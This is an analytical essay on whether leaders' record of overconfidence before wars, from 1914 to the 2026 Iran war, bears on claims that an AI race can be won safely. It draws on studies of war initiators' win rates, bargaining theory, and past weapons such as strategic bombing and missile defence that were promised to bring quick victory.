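# Does leaders' overconfidence before wars count against claims that an AI race can be won safely?

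## The claim and the question

Leaders have often promised a short, cheap victory when taking their countries to war, then fought a long and expensive one. Political scientists and historians have studied this habit for decades, usually calling it overconfidence. Since about 2024, heads of government and of AI companies have commonly made a related promise, that their side can win a race to build much more capable artificial intelligence and that the risks of racing are tolerable. Whether the poor record of wartime promises counts against the AI promises, and by how much, depends on what the two have in common.

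On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Donald Trump projected that the war would last "four to five weeks", according to PolitiFact (2026). Six months into the war, ABC News' *Trump used to say he saw a quick end* (2026) reported that it was not over and had cost the United States more than $37.5 billion. In September Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", and ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also said winning would help address the technology's risks. The fact that Trump made both statements proves nothing by itself, since a person can misjudge a war and be right about a technology.

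### The terms

An AI race is a competition between states or firms to be first to build much more capable AI, in which the competitors believe that going slower risks losing. Such a race looks worth running because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals and they could not reverse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's standard of "complete world domination" and notes that people who favour racing rarely use the term. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", though in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage".

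In this report, the safe-win claim is the claim that one side can win an AI race with a decisive advantage and at acceptable risk. The term is not standard, and few leaders have made the whole claim at once. Trump came close to it over two days in November 2026. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). The next day he said that the United States was leading, that China was second and that "there really is no third place" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026).

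Overconfidence means being more certain of one's judgements, or more optimistic about one's own side's chances, than the evidence supports. Political psychologists usually mean excessive certainty, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials. Writers on the outbreak of wars more often mean excessive optimism about winning. Mutual optimism is when both sides of a dispute think their chances are good, so that their estimates of winning add up to more than 100 percent. If each side puts its chance at 60 percent, at least one would have to lower its estimate once the two pooled what they know.

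Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Events that a well-calibrated person calls 90 percent likely happen about nine times in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and for a new kind of event there may be none. Forecasters then turn to a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to help predict it. The discount is how much to lower a stated probability given how similar claims turned out. For example, if leaders who put their chances at 90 percent were right 60 percent of the time, a newcomer's claim of 90 percent should be lowered to 60, a discount of 30 points, unless there is other evidence for it. People mostly dispute whether AI claims and war claims belong in one reference class.

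### Five parts

Five things have to go right for anyone to win an AI race safely, and each depends on the ones before it. Each also has a counterpart in war.

| Part of the safe-win claim | Wartime counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1. We get there first | Our forces win the opening campaign |
| 2. The lead is decisive | Success in battle makes the enemy submit |
| 3. The lead lasts long enough to use | The enemy submits before it can recover or adapt |
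| 4. The system stays under control | Our leaders can limit the war and end it when they choose |
| 5. Rivals do not stop us by sabotage or war | Other powers stay out, and the enemy does not escalate |

The probability that all five parts are true is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2), and so on. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each part, given the earlier ones, is 59 percent sure of all five. At 80 percent for each part, the total is 33 percent. The probabilities are conditional because the parts are related. A side that arrives with a long lead probably also keeps it longer and has more time for safety work, so multiplying five separate guesses without adjusting for this gives too low a total.

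Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one side can come first in an AI race, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two rivals could look at the same evidence and each believe they were ahead.

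Opinion varies most on whether a lead would be decisive. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the researcher Delaney estimates a greater than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A reader who had spent part of that year on the same question put the chance below 10 percent, arguing that almost none of the military capabilities people expect from superintelligence would reliably destroy a nuclear power's ability to strike back. Past wars give some support to the reader's view. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was stronger by every measure and still failed to get the political result it wanted. So "robust military superiority" may fall well short of Bostrom's standard.

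Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead in an AI race short-lived. Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914 also depended on a short window, since the army had to defeat France quickly and then turn its forces on Russia.

Control has the loosest wartime counterpart of the five. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems, whoever built them. Leaders do lose control of the course of wars, but an army does not ordinarily acquire aims that nobody gave it. Rendall and colleagues regard two dangers of an AI race, being overtaken and setting off a war, as familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control as new. The war record is therefore least informative about loss of control, the danger that most worries many AI researchers.

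Leaders can also misjudge whether other states will interfere. Germany in 1914 wrongly expected Britain to stay neutral, and Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, judges that the entry of the United States largely decided that war. In an AI race, the motive to interfere grows with the size of the prize. Delaney reasons that a state with a decisive advantage could break any promise it had made beforehand, so its rivals have grounds to attack before it gets there. The safe-win claim needs both a decisive lead and rivals that do not interfere, but the more likely the lead is to be decisive, the more reason rivals have to interfere. One can be highly confident of both only by supposing that the rivals will not see the lead coming or will not dare to act. Neither supposition is absurd, since Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and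 that nuclear-armed states will hesitate to bomb each other's data centres.

An attack would most likely come before anyone had reached the goal of the race, so the table doesn't follow the likely order of events. To avoid counting the risk of attack twice, the first four parts assume that rivals compete without attacking, and the fifth covers the whole risk.

### When past errors are evidence

A confident statement is evidence only to the extent that people make it more often when it is true than when it is false. If 95 of every 100 leaders who won their wars had promised victory, and 85 of every 100 who lost had promised it too, hearing the promise should multiply the odds of victory by 95/85, or about 1.1. That would raise an even chance to roughly 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to other confident claims. A record of error makes confidence weaker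 evidence without changing the other evidence. A country with a measured lead in chips or models still has that lead, and no number of lost wars can show that an AI race is unwinnable.

Whether leaders' overconfidence before wars counts at all against claims that an AI race can be won safely depends on why the leaders were wrong. If the cause is human nature, people running an AI race should be prone to the same error. The political scientist Dominic Johnson, writing for RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, traced states' habit of overestimating their power to biases that all people share. Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *The Rubicon Theory of War*, proposed a more specific mechanism in which people become closed-minded, optimistic and prone to an illusion of control once they have made a decision. A company board that has committed to racing seems as prone to this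 as a war cabinet.

Other causes are specific to certain institutions. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, his lecture notes for MIT students, describes how professional militaries spread the belief that conquest is easy. They must justify large demands on society, and they have a near monopoly on the relevant expertise. AI companies resemble them in both ways, but this is only suggestive, and Van Evera grants that the theory does not fit many militaries, perhaps most.

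Some lost wars involve no overconfidence. Jervis argues that a war initiator, the state that first uses large-scale force, may rationally fight at poor odds if it finds peace intolerable. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, in a war it went on to win, its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. In *Fatalism and War* (2024), an International Security podcast episode, Dominic Tierney discusses leaders who fight because they think war is coming anyway. Mateusz notes that advocates of an AI race commonly make a similar claim, that China would race whatever the United States did. A race that began for that reason could go badly even if no one had been too sure of victory, and a discount for overconfidence would then correct for the wrong error.

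Hindsight also distorts the record, because people remember the part of a statement that turned out to be wrong. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the war "could last, you know, six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." He had just called its length "not knowable" (CNN 2003). Trump, too, followed his "four to five weeks" by saying that the United States could go on for far longer. Leaders' public words may also differ from their private beliefs, since they speak to reassure their citizens and frighten their enemies. And as Jervis points out, someone who thinks a thing will happen nine times in ten has not been shown wrong when it fails to happen once.

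Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* also draws on a skewed set of cases. It discusses the Schlieffen Plan, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Ukraine, nearly all of them failures, and only briefly acknowledges quick victories. Jervis observes that scholars study conflict more than peace, so leaders who judged their chances poor and decided not to fight hardly appear in the literature. This weakens any claim that leaders in general are overconfident. It does less to defend those racing to build AI, because they are selected in the same way. People who think a race unwinnable or too dangerous tend not to enter it, so those who do enter are disproportionately optimists.

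### Three errors that look like one

When people say that leaders were wrong about a war, they may mean that the leaders overestimated their chance of winning, underestimated the cost, or misjudged what winning would bring. Van Evera's catalogue of false beliefs includes one of each kind: "conquest is easy", "war is cheap" and "empires are valuable".

Leaders have correctly predicted victory while misjudging the losses or the aftermath. According to Jervis, all the participants in the First World War expected it to be short. Britain and France were right that they would win but badly wrong about the losses. In 2003 the United States correctly forecast military success in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein fell quickly, but it was wrong about what would follow. Iran is harder to classify. Trump said in November 2026 that the war was "militarily, effectively over", according to Business Standard's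 *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026), while his administration was still seeking a long-term way to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme. Yeni Şafak's *Trump does not want to resume Iran war for now* describes the resulting policy as "no new war, no talks and no lasting peace". The war damaged Iran's forces but cost more than forecast, and it is still unclear whether the United States will get what it fought for.

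Leaders can misjudge the consequences of losing in the same way. Jervis writes that the United States fought in Vietnam mainly to prevent the chain of Communist gains and the loss of credibility that it expected to follow defeat. Neither happened after the United States lost.

In an AI race, the chance of winning is mostly the chance of getting there first. The harm and expense include loss of control, what rivals might do, and the money spent. The size of the prize depends on whether the lead is decisive and lasts. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about the prize, since it means that the outcome settles everything and includes no odds for either side. Counts of won and lost wars bear only on the chance of winning, while failed forecasts of a war's length bear on the harm and expense. Applying a discount for one kind of error to another requires some reason to think that the same people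 make both.

### Two answers

On one view, leaders' overconfidence before wars is a warning about any contest. According to the Brookings commentary, wars often begin when an aggressor develops a theory of rapid, easy victory, frequently based on a new technology it believes it has acquired first, and AI could encourage such theories. That warning concerns wars fought with AI. Extending it to the AI race itself requires the further premise that the cause of overconfidence is not specific to war, which Johnson's work supports. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists five conditions that make war more likely, and false optimism about the outcome is the only one he does not consider rare today.

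On the other view, war is the wrong comparison because an AI race has no battlefield or enemy army. Another of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look to rivals mostly like a benign commercial product. In that case, nobody would have to submit to anyone, and the loser may end up buying the winner's services. Firms can also test their systems continually, whereas generals cannot test a war. People who hold this view can accept everything historians say about 1914 and still consider it irrelevant to an AI race.

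They can accept the discount and still want to race, because a gamble at poor odds is sometimes the best option available. Let W be the value of winning safely, L the value of racing and failing, and C the value of holding back. Racing is the better choice when the chance of a safe win exceeds (C − L)/(W − L). With W at 100, C at 40 and L at 30, the threshold is about 14 percent, so racing is still the better choice after a discount from 90 percent to 60. But a critic whom Mateusz quotes calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. If failure can mean that, L might be −100. The threshold would then be 70 percent, and the same discount would make holding back the better choice.

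## What leaders expected of wars and what they got

Historians compare what a government planned or promised before a war with what followed, usually one war at a time. This work covers few wars, and writers tend to pick the ones that went badly. Political scientists count how often the states that started wars won them. Their counts cover nearly every large war between states over long periods but don't include leaders' expectations, so anyone who uses them to measure overconfidence has to assume what the leaders thought.

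### Eight forecasts

| War (attacker) | Expected length or cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1866, Austria (Prussia) | Fast deployment by rail and an early decisive battle | Won in seven weeks |
| 1904, Russia (Japan) | Army: even odds. Navy: loss of half its forces | Won in 19 months |
| 1914, France (Germany) | France beaten in about six weeks | Defeat after more than four years |
| 1941, Soviet Union (Germany) | A rapid campaign; planners allowed 9 to 17 weeks | Defeat after nearly four years |
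| 1991, Iraq (US-led coalition) | President Bush hoped for a short fight; some planners feared thousands of American dead | Won in six weeks, with about 150 American battle deaths |
| 2003, Iraq (United States) | Vice President Cheney: "weeks rather than months" | Baghdad fell in three weeks; troops stayed more than eight years |
| 2022, Ukraine (Russia) | About ten days to take over the country, in plans that British and Ukrainian analysts reconstructed | Retreat from Kyiv after five weeks, then years of war |
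| 2026, Iran (United States and Israel) | President Trump: "four to five weeks" | Ceasefire in the sixth week; no settlement by 1 December |

Germany in 1914 and 1941 and Russia in 2022 ended up in very different wars from the ones they had planned. Prussia got the war it planned, and the coalition of 1991 had an easier time than its planners feared. The American forecasts of 2003 and 2026 were about right for the opening campaign but badly wrong about how long the United States would need to get the political result it wanted. These leaders could predict that their forces would win the opening campaign, but not whether the enemy would then submit. If the same holds for AI, a government's ability to judge who will get there first is weak evidence that it is right to expect the lead to be decisive.

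These eight wars were chosen to include both right and wrong forecasts, so they can't show how often leaders' forecasts are right. The forecasts also differ in kind. Japan's was a private estimate by the armed services, while Cheney gave his in a television interview days before the invasion, when he had strong reason to sound confident.

### The Iran war

Trump repeatedly predicted an early end to the Iran war, and CBS News' *When will the Iran war end?* lists his forecasts. On 1 March, the day after the first strikes, he spoke of four to five weeks. On 9 March he said he thought the war was "very complete, pretty much". On 31 March he said that American forces would leave in two or three weeks, and on 8 June he told supporters to expect "total victory" within two weeks. By late August, the Associated Press reported, he claimed to be in no hurry. The missed dates should not be counted as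 separate errors, because a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy is about to give in will miss every date he sets until he changes his mind.

Trump's original forecast was more accurate than it looks. The New York Times asked him how long the United States and Israel could keep up the intensity of their attack, and he answered that "we intended four to five weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Iran conflict could last ‘four to five weeks’*. The two sides announced a ceasefire on 7 April, 38 days after the bombing began, so his forecast for the air campaign was only a few days out. In the same interview he warned that American deaths, then three, could go "quite a bit higher".

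The rest of the war has not followed any forecast. In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, but it soon broke down in a dispute over who controls the Strait of Hormuz. As of 1 December, the United States was blockading Iranian ports and helping tankers through the strait, while Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In November the US Department of Defense put military spending on the war at $48.3 billion.

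Officials disagree about whether the war has worked. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes a senior European official who said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening Iran's hardliners and worsening the nuclear problem. It also cites an American official who said economic pressure was devastating Iran so badly that Trump did not need major combat. Both officials were anonymous, and both have a policy to defend. *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (JNS, 2026) reports Trump's statement on 20 November that he would "absolutely" do it again, and his claim that he had initially expected oil to reach $300 a barrel. If so, he overestimated the war's effect on oil prices, though a president defending an unpopular war has a motive to exaggerate his earlier fears. Several former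 negotiators and officials think that fighting could resume, so any verdict on the war is provisional.

### Counting who won

In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut tried to measure how often states that start wars win them. They identified the initiator in 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and looked up the results in two standard datasets. Initiators won 61 percent of the wars according to the Correlates of War and 49 percent according to the Militarized Interstate Disputes, which more often records a stalemate or an unclear result. Lindley and Schildkraut report the average, 55 percent.

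| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1991 | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

The fall in initiators' success rate after 1900 appears under every coding Lindley and Schildkraut tried, but the rate itself is much less certain. Their *Technical Appendix for "Is War Rational?"* reports that the two datasets name different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars. A rule based on the first militarised action makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War, so they mainly treat the state that wanted to overturn the status quo as the initiator, rather than the first to use large-scale force. Under the usual definition, initiators won 62 percent of all the wars with one set of outcomes and 50 percent with the other. The status quo rule can also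 hide a successful attack. Because Iraq wanted to change the status quo in 1990, the coalition's quick victory the next year counts as a failure by the initiator.

Draws account for part of the drop in initiators' win rate. Among wars with a clear winner, initiators won nearly two thirds overall and a little under half since 1945. The postwar sample is also small. In the Correlates of War data, initiators won 8 of 23 wars from 1946 to 1991, which is statistically compatible with an underlying win rate anywhere from about 19 to 55 percent.

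The political scientists Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray (1994) found a different pattern in a longer series of just over 100 wars that involved at least one great power. Lindley and Schildkraut report that initiators in this series won 56, 52 and 53 percent of the wars in the first three centuries after 1495, then 74 percent in the 19th century and 67 percent in the 20th. The initiators' win rate falls from the 19th century to the 20th in both series, but in Wang and Ray's the fall is small and the rate stays above its level before 1800. Wang and Ray concluded that the variation gave some support both to scholars who see war as a calculated choice and to scholars who see it as a blunder. The two results are compatible because Wang and Ray left out wars among minor states, and the great powers they studied often attacked much weaker countries.

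An attacker's strength relative to its target matters a lot. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, initiators won 76 percent of 25 one-on-one wars against opponents with less than a third of their strength. Initiators that were stronger than their targets by less than three to one did no better than initiators weaker than their targets, and possibly somewhat worse. That group contains only 11 wars, but it doesn't support the expectation that a modest lead will be decisive. Initiators also did badly when other states intervened. They won 22 percent of the nine wars in which at least one country joined the target's side after the first day. Much stronger initiators won two of the eight wars that any outsider joined.

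Initiators that lost also suffered 3.3 to 4.1 times as many deaths as those that won. Wars that outsiders joined lasted 831 days on average, compared with 321 days for other wars.

Lindley and Schildkraut add that states kept starting wars at a roughly constant rate after 1920 despite the worsening odds, and infer that states are not learning. But the number of states grew several-fold over that period, so the average state started wars less often. Some governments may have learned, in which case those that didn't would account for a larger share of the later wars.

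### Why confidence might run too high

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars begin when two states disagree about their relative strength and end when the fighting has settled the disagreement. If so, at least one side in most wars expects a victory it will not get. Leaders base their expectations on things such as their view of the two armies, whether they think outsiders will join, how united their own country and the enemy's seem, and their memory of earlier wars. They can be wrong about any of these without being irrational. States that start wars do poorly when outsiders join, which fits Blainey's account well. Hindustan Times reports that in the first days of the Iran war, Trump told The New York Times that the American operation in Venezuela was "the perfect scenario". His remark fits the account too, because a recent easy success is a natural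 guide to what comes next but may be a bad one.

In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson argues that healthy people systematically overrate their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects, and that evolution favoured these illusions because they helped our ancestors to persist in a fight and to bluff. If he is right, leaders will be too optimistic even when they have good information. Unlike most writers on the subject, Johnson also examined crises that ended without a war. He judged that overconfidence was stronger in 1914 and over Vietnam than in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These are only four cases, and Johnson judged them himself to test his own theory, but without the peaceful ones he would have had nothing to compare the wars with.

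Permanent human illusions can't easily explain why governments are often cautious in peacetime. Johnson and Tierney address this with their Rubicon theory of war, which is borrowed from experimental psychology and is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war. People who have yet to decide are in a deliberative state of mind and weigh costs and benefits fairly evenly. Once they feel they have decided, they switch to an implemental state of mind, in which they think about how to carry out the decision. They look for information that supports it and dismiss the rest, which makes them more optimistic. In international politics, the switch can happen before any fighting, as soon as leaders believe that war is certain. They then make more ambitious plans and see less room for a bargain, which makes war more likely.

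Around 1905 the German general Helmuth von Moltke the younger warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long and exhausting national struggle. In 1914 he went to war on a plan that required him to beat France in weeks. Johnson and Tierney's theory would predict this, but Moltke may also have kept his doubts and had no other plan ready. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the moment when a decision starts to feel final, and a historian who knows the outcome can place it wherever the optimism begins. If the theory is right, forecasts made after committing to a course, such as the one Trump gave for Iran once the bombing had started, deserve less trust than forecasts made before.

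### From lost wars to bad forecasts

Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, and treat every defeat of an initiator as a sign of miscalculation or misperception. Their definition of miscalculation includes even a perfect calculation from incomplete information if the result disappoints. So their count doesn't separate overconfident leaders from careful ones who lacked a crucial fact.

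We can't tell from a win rate whether leaders were overconfident unless we know what they expected. If initiators thought on average that they had a 55 percent chance and won 55 percent of their wars, their average estimate was right. Lindley and Schildkraut treat a win rate of two thirds as a sign of good calculation and one third as a sign of bad calculation, but admit that such thresholds are "in the eye of the beholder". The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that initiators had won 42 of 58 wars, and took that as evidence that states go to war on purpose and with reason. Lindley and Schildkraut point out that bad luck cannot easily explain the decline in initiators' win rate since 1900, because luck ought to favour neither side. The decline could still reflect leaders who knowingly took worse gambles.

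Leaders rarely wrote down a probability, which is why the Japanese estimate of 1904 is so useful. More often they had only verbal forecasts, which are too vague to use for calculating calibration. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase meant about 30 percent, but Kennedy's circle took it to mean something more encouraging.

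Some leaders who start wars don't expect to win on the battlefield. Many historians think that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not defeat it, but hoping that a limited war would bring international pressure and recover territory that Egypt had lost in 1967. Israel had the better of the fighting, but by 1982 Egypt had regained all of the Sinai peninsula except one small disputed strip. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win outright. No doubt he would, but overconfidence depends on what he expected, not on what he preferred. Counting victories would class his decision as a miscalculation even though his forecast was fairly accurate.

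The wars that leaders decided not to start are a bigger gap in the evidence. Suppose that 100 leaders each have a true 50 percent chance of winning a war, and that half of them guess 70 percent and half guess 30, so their guesses are right on average. If only the optimists attack, the record will contain 50 wars whose initiators claimed a 70 percent chance and won half the time. Leaders will look overconfident by 20 points, although there is no general bias. The error in the record may therefore not come from human nature, but it still makes sense to subtract the 20 points from the estimate of a leader who has chosen to attack, because that leader is one of the optimists.

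Missing cases also distort the record in the other direction. Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 without a fight, so one of his successful gambles does not appear in any list of wars. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 with hardly any deaths, far below the threshold of 1,000. When the weaker side agrees that it would lose, it often gives way, so the aggressor forecasts correctly but no war occurs. The wars that do occur tend to be those in which the two sides disagreed about the odds, so at least one side is almost certain to be disappointed. The lists therefore make aggressors look like worse forecasters than they are.

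How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is judged. The American forecast for Iraq looked excellent in May 2003 and terrible by 2006. The political scientist Page Fortna, whose work on drawn wars Lindley and Schildkraut discuss, has asked whether recent wars seem to end less clearly partly because scholars have not yet had time to see how they turned out. Hindsight also affects which forecasts get noticed, because people search the archives for foolish predictions after a disaster but have little reason to do so after a victory.

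### Explanations without bias

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. Suppose that state A would win a war with probability *p*, that the prize is worth 1, and that war would cost A an amount *a* and its rival B an amount *b*. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A should accept any settlement that gives it more than that. B should be willing to concede anything up to *p* + *b*. Since both costs are positive, both sides always prefer some range of settlements to war. If *p* is 60 percent and war would cost each side 10 percent of the prize, both would prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 percent of the prize.

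Optimism can eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. If A puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent, it will hold out for at least 65. If B puts A's chance at only 45 percent, it will concede no more than 55. Their estimates of their own chances, 75 percent for A and 55 for B, add up to 130. In general, optimism prevents a deal only when the two estimates exceed 100 percent by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 20 points. The greater those losses, the more optimistic the two sides must be to prevent a deal.

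Fearon argued that reasonable leaders can disagree about the odds of winning a war. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe what the other tells it. Revealing a secret plan to prove one's strength may also ruin the plan. Fearon described another route to war that requires no disagreement about the odds. A state that expects to grow weaker may attack now because it cannot trust its rival to honour a bargain later. German leaders in 1914 feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to fight. The same worry arises when one side expects the other to get powerful AI first.

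Erik Gartzke's 1999 article *War Is in the Error Term* took the argument further. Gartzke argued that if governments could see which disputes would end in war, they would adjust their demands to avoid it. War must therefore come from something they could not see, and a scholar looking at the same public facts could not have seen it either. On Gartzke's view, explaining a particular war by the foolishness of the people who started it often just describes what they did not know.

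Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay raised a serious objection in 2007 to the idea that rational leaders can go to war because both are optimistic. They argued that a rational leader should treat the enemy's willingness to fight as information. If B is ready for war, B probably knows something that ought to lower A's confidence, and B should reason the same way about A. In their model, rational leaders never go to war out of mutual optimism alone when either side can still choose a settlement. Other theorists dispute the model's assumptions, especially that one side can always impose a peaceful outcome. But if Fey and Ramsay are right, leaders who fight out of mutual optimism have failed to draw an obvious inference, an error much like overconfidence.

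The best way to tell the explanations apart is probably to ask what each leader could have known. In August 1941 the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the planners had reckoned on about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Soviet secrecy explains much of the error, though contempt for the Soviet state helped to keep German planners from checking their estimate. The United States had less excuse in 2003. A month before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying the country would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress that the estimate was "wildly off the mark".

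## New weapons that were expected to bring quick victory

The officials who dismissed Shinseki's estimate in 2003 did so partly because they thought precise weapons and better surveillance would let a small force do what had once taken a large one. The claim that a country can win an AI race and then dominate its rivals also depends on a technology, so promises about new weapons are a closer comparison than wartime promises in general. These promises vary in size, though. The first theorists of air power promised that it would end wars within days, whereas the officials who backed the naval railgun promised only a much better gun.

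### Bombing cities into surrender

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombing could win a war quickly. He imagined an air force of 50 bombing units, each able to destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across with about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs. It could wreck 50 factories, rail junctions or city centres in a day. He expected civilians to panic, flee to the countryside and rise up to demand peace "before their army and navy had time to mobilize at all". Douhet thought defence was nearly hopeless because bombers could strike anywhere, so a country would need a force as strong as the attackers' at every place worth protecting. He thought its only real protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground.

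According to UBC Press' *The Command of the Air* (2009), scholars such as Raymond Flugel consider Douhet's theories crucial at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its air officers before the Second World War. The German air force bombed London for months in 1940 and 1941 without breaking the city's morale. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* gives much of the credit to a million ordinary Londoners who volunteered to keep the city running.

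The best evidence comes from Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) inspected bombed plants and cities and questioned thousands of Germans, including most of the surviving leaders. Allied aircraft had dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs, about as much as Douhet's imaginary force would have dropped in seven years of daily raids. Yet the Survey found that the city raids before autumn 1944 did not substantially affect German war production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, and output recovered within weeks of a raid.

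Douhet was partly right about morale. After the British burned much of Hamburg in the summer of 1943, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, told Hitler that more attacks like it might soon end the war. The Survey concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been allowed to, but most kept going to work. Douhet had not considered how much misery a police state could make people endure.

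He also believed that slow, heavily armed aircraft flying in formation could always beat faster fighters. American commanders held a similar view until 14 October 1943, when they sent 228 bombers beyond the range of their escorts to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The Germans shot down 62 and damaged another 138. The Americans did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months, while the Germans dispersed the industry and redesigned equipment to use other bearings. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings measurably affected essential war production.

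Even so, the Survey judged Allied air power "decisive in the war in Western Europe". Long-range escort fighters helped to defeat the German air force in early 1944, and bombers could then attack the same targets repeatedly. Raids on synthetic oil plants cut their monthly output from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September. Leuna, the largest plant, had to be attacked 22 times. Attacks on railways and canals then disorganised the whole economy. The American Secretary of War had set up the Survey, so its favourable verdict calls for some caution, but its staff were frank about the campaign's failures. Allied planners had never relied on bombing alone, and correctly expected ground armies to settle the war.

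### Shock and awe

The idea of breaking an enemy's will with one sudden attack returned after the Cold War. *Shock and Awe* (Ullman and Wade, 1996), a book from the US National Defense University, proposed a doctrine of "rapid dominance", in which an attacker would combine overwhelming power, superior knowledge of the battlefield and spectacular displays of force to paralyse the enemy and destroy its will to fight (Military Wiki, *Shock and awe*). In 2003 the Bush administration hoped that precision strikes of this kind would make the invasion of Iraq a "cakewalk", according to Brookings.

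By the second and third weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, critics were asking where the shock and awe had gone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Happened to Shock and Awe?* reports that Baghdad fell after 20 days and that six months later people in the military were avoiding the phrase. The early critics were wrong, since the army took the capital quickly. But Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that the insurgency that followed exposed the limits of advanced weapons in achieving political aims. Lin is one of the few writers to examine promises about several weapons together.

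The British had a similar experience in Afghanistan, where their enemy also had far inferior weapons. National Security Journal's *The Tragedy of Interwar Thinking* reports that the British expected their 2006 deployment to Helmand province to last three years and cost £808 million. When they left fifteen years later, the deployment had cost 33 times that amount.

### Missile defence, railguns and hypersonic missiles

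In 1961 the US Army's director of research, Richard Morse, told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop Soviet missiles. Five years later the Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems with its successor. The government announced a thin nationwide defence against China in 1967, then reduced the plan in 1969 to protecting American missile silos. The army opened a single site, called Safeguard, in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. The engineers may well have been right that an interceptor could destroy a missile, but the Soviet Union could send more missiles than the site could handle.

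President Reagan revived the idea in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to combine interceptors, lasers and satellites. Its director, James Abrahamson, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it". According to Lin, the programme cost tens of billions of dollars but produced no defensive weapon that was deployed. A later project put a powerful laser on a Boeing 747 to shoot down missiles just after launch. Robert Gates, who was defence secretary during part of the project, objected that it would require a fleet of 747s "circling slowly inside enemy air space". The military mothballed it in 2011.

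The naval railgun uses electricity to fire a projectile along two rails, at ranges that could exceed 200 nautical miles. Navy officials and contractors called it revolutionary. In tests it fired projectiles at the promised speeds, but the heat wore out its barrels quickly, and it needed so much power that it fired slowly and strained ships' electrical supply. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. Its failure doesn't show that funding it was a mistake, because that is a modest price for finding out whether a weapon works. But officials were wrong to describe a long shot as a coming revolution.

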